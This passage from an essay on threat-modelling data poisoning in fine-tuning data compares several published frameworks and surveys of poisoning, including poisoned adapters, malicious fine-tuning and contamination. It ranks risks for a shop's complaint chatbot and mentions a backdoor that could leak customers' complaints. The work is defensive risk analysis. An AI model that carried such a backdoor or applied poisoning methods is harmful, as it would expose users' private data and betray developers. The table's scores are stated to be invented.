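Published frameworks cover much more than training data, but most work with units larger than a field. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, arranges its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the stage of the system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Slides by Vassilev, a co-author, list the capabilities as control of the training set, the model or the source code, and the ability to query the model. This structure is sound for a threat model, but a developer working with fine-tuning data still has to work out which fields "control of the training set" includes, since a ranker and an answer writer control quite different fields.

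OWASP divides data poisoning mainly by where the attacker changes the data, and it includes data that people enter while a system is running, such as favourable reviews from fake accounts. It comes closer than the others to recording authorship. In one of its examples, one company supplies data that another labels, and it recommends tracking who owns and wrote a dataset and which people or groups had access to it over its lifetime. A developer would only need to extend these records from whole datasets to individual fields.

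In their survey, Li and colleagues describe four types of access: adding examples to the training data, changing the model's weights directly, publishing a poisoned adapter (a small file of extra weights that others merge into their models), and uploading data to a fine-tuning service. The first type covers all five contributors in the table above. The second and third fill a gap in a worksheet of fields, which will not show that somebody poisoned the base model before fine-tuning began.

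Bowen and colleagues' three threat models differ mainly in intent. In malicious fine-tuning, a customer deliberately uploads harmful examples. In intentional contamination, an outsider publishes poisoned text where a developer is likely to collect it. Imperfect curation involves no attacker. In their example, a company wants a politically balanced model to edit news, but its training articles mostly take one side on some issues. Each article may be genuine and its author honest, so asking who wrote each field would not expose the problem, but asking who chose the records, and how, might.

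*FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) describes a tool that ranks risks instead of just classifying them. The system's owner picks one threat actor, such as an employee, a customer or an outside attacker, and answers a questionnaire. The tool converts the answers into scores between 0 and 1 for how feasible an attack would be and how much damage it would do, then combines these with success rates from published research to produce the ranking. Choosing a specific actor suits the field-by-field method well, since the developer could run the tool once for each kind of contributor. The tool's main weakness for fine-tuning is its use of published success rates, which depend heavily on the model, the learning rate and the attacker's goal.

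### Deciding which risks to accept

One objection is that this approach makes fine-tuning unworkable. Almost every field gets the lowest integrity level, and checking every field of 100,000 records is impractical. The integrity rule doesn't help narrow down what to check, because it doesn't distinguish likely attacks from far-fetched ones.

The developer can rank the fields by how easily an attacker could gain access and how much influence that access would give. Suppose the shop scores both from 0 to 1, much as Shapira and colleagues do for feasibility and impact, and multiplies them:

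| What the attacker can write | Ease of access | Influence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Preference label | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Complaint and label on the same record | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Instruction | 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

These scores are invented, and small differences between them aren't meaningful. But they show that the shop was right to leave the instruction until last, even though one change to it would affect every record. The list should also include combinations, because a contractor who poses as a customer and then ranks the replies to his own complaint is as serious as any risk from a single field. The shop can nearly eliminate this risk by assigning complaints to contractors at random, and it makes sense to do that first because it costs almost nothing.

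One reason to accept some of the remaining risk is the cost of reducing it. If ranking a pair costs 20 cents, ranking all 100,000 pairs a second time costs $20,000. Suppose the shop thinks there is a 1% chance of an attack that would cost it $50,000 in lost sales. The expected loss is $500, so a full second ranking isn't worthwhile even if it were certain to stop the attack. If the same model could issue refunds and an attack might cost $5 million, the expected loss would be $50,000 and the second ranking would be well worth the money. The 1% is a guess, because published experiments measure how well attacks work, not how often people try them.

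Refusing outside data has drawbacks too. A model trained only on complaints that staff imagined would probably serve customers worse, because customers know what they want to complain about. A developer who used only staff-written text would still depend on a base model trained on the public web.

OWASP similarly says of supply chains that governance helps an organisation detect problems, contain them and respond sooner, but does not remove risk, and that decisions about trust often remain a matter of probability. A risk is therefore easier to accept when the developer could notice and reverse the damage. The shop could keep the previous version of its model, store the author of every record, and require an employee to approve refunds over $50.

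The weakness of this argument is that the developer may not be the one harmed. If a backdoor in the chatbot reveals what other customers wrote in their complaints, the shop's lost sales are a poor measure of the harm, and restoring the old model won't make the complaints private again. For that kind of harm, the shop would do better to remove the private details before training than to estimate how likely someone is to try to extract them.
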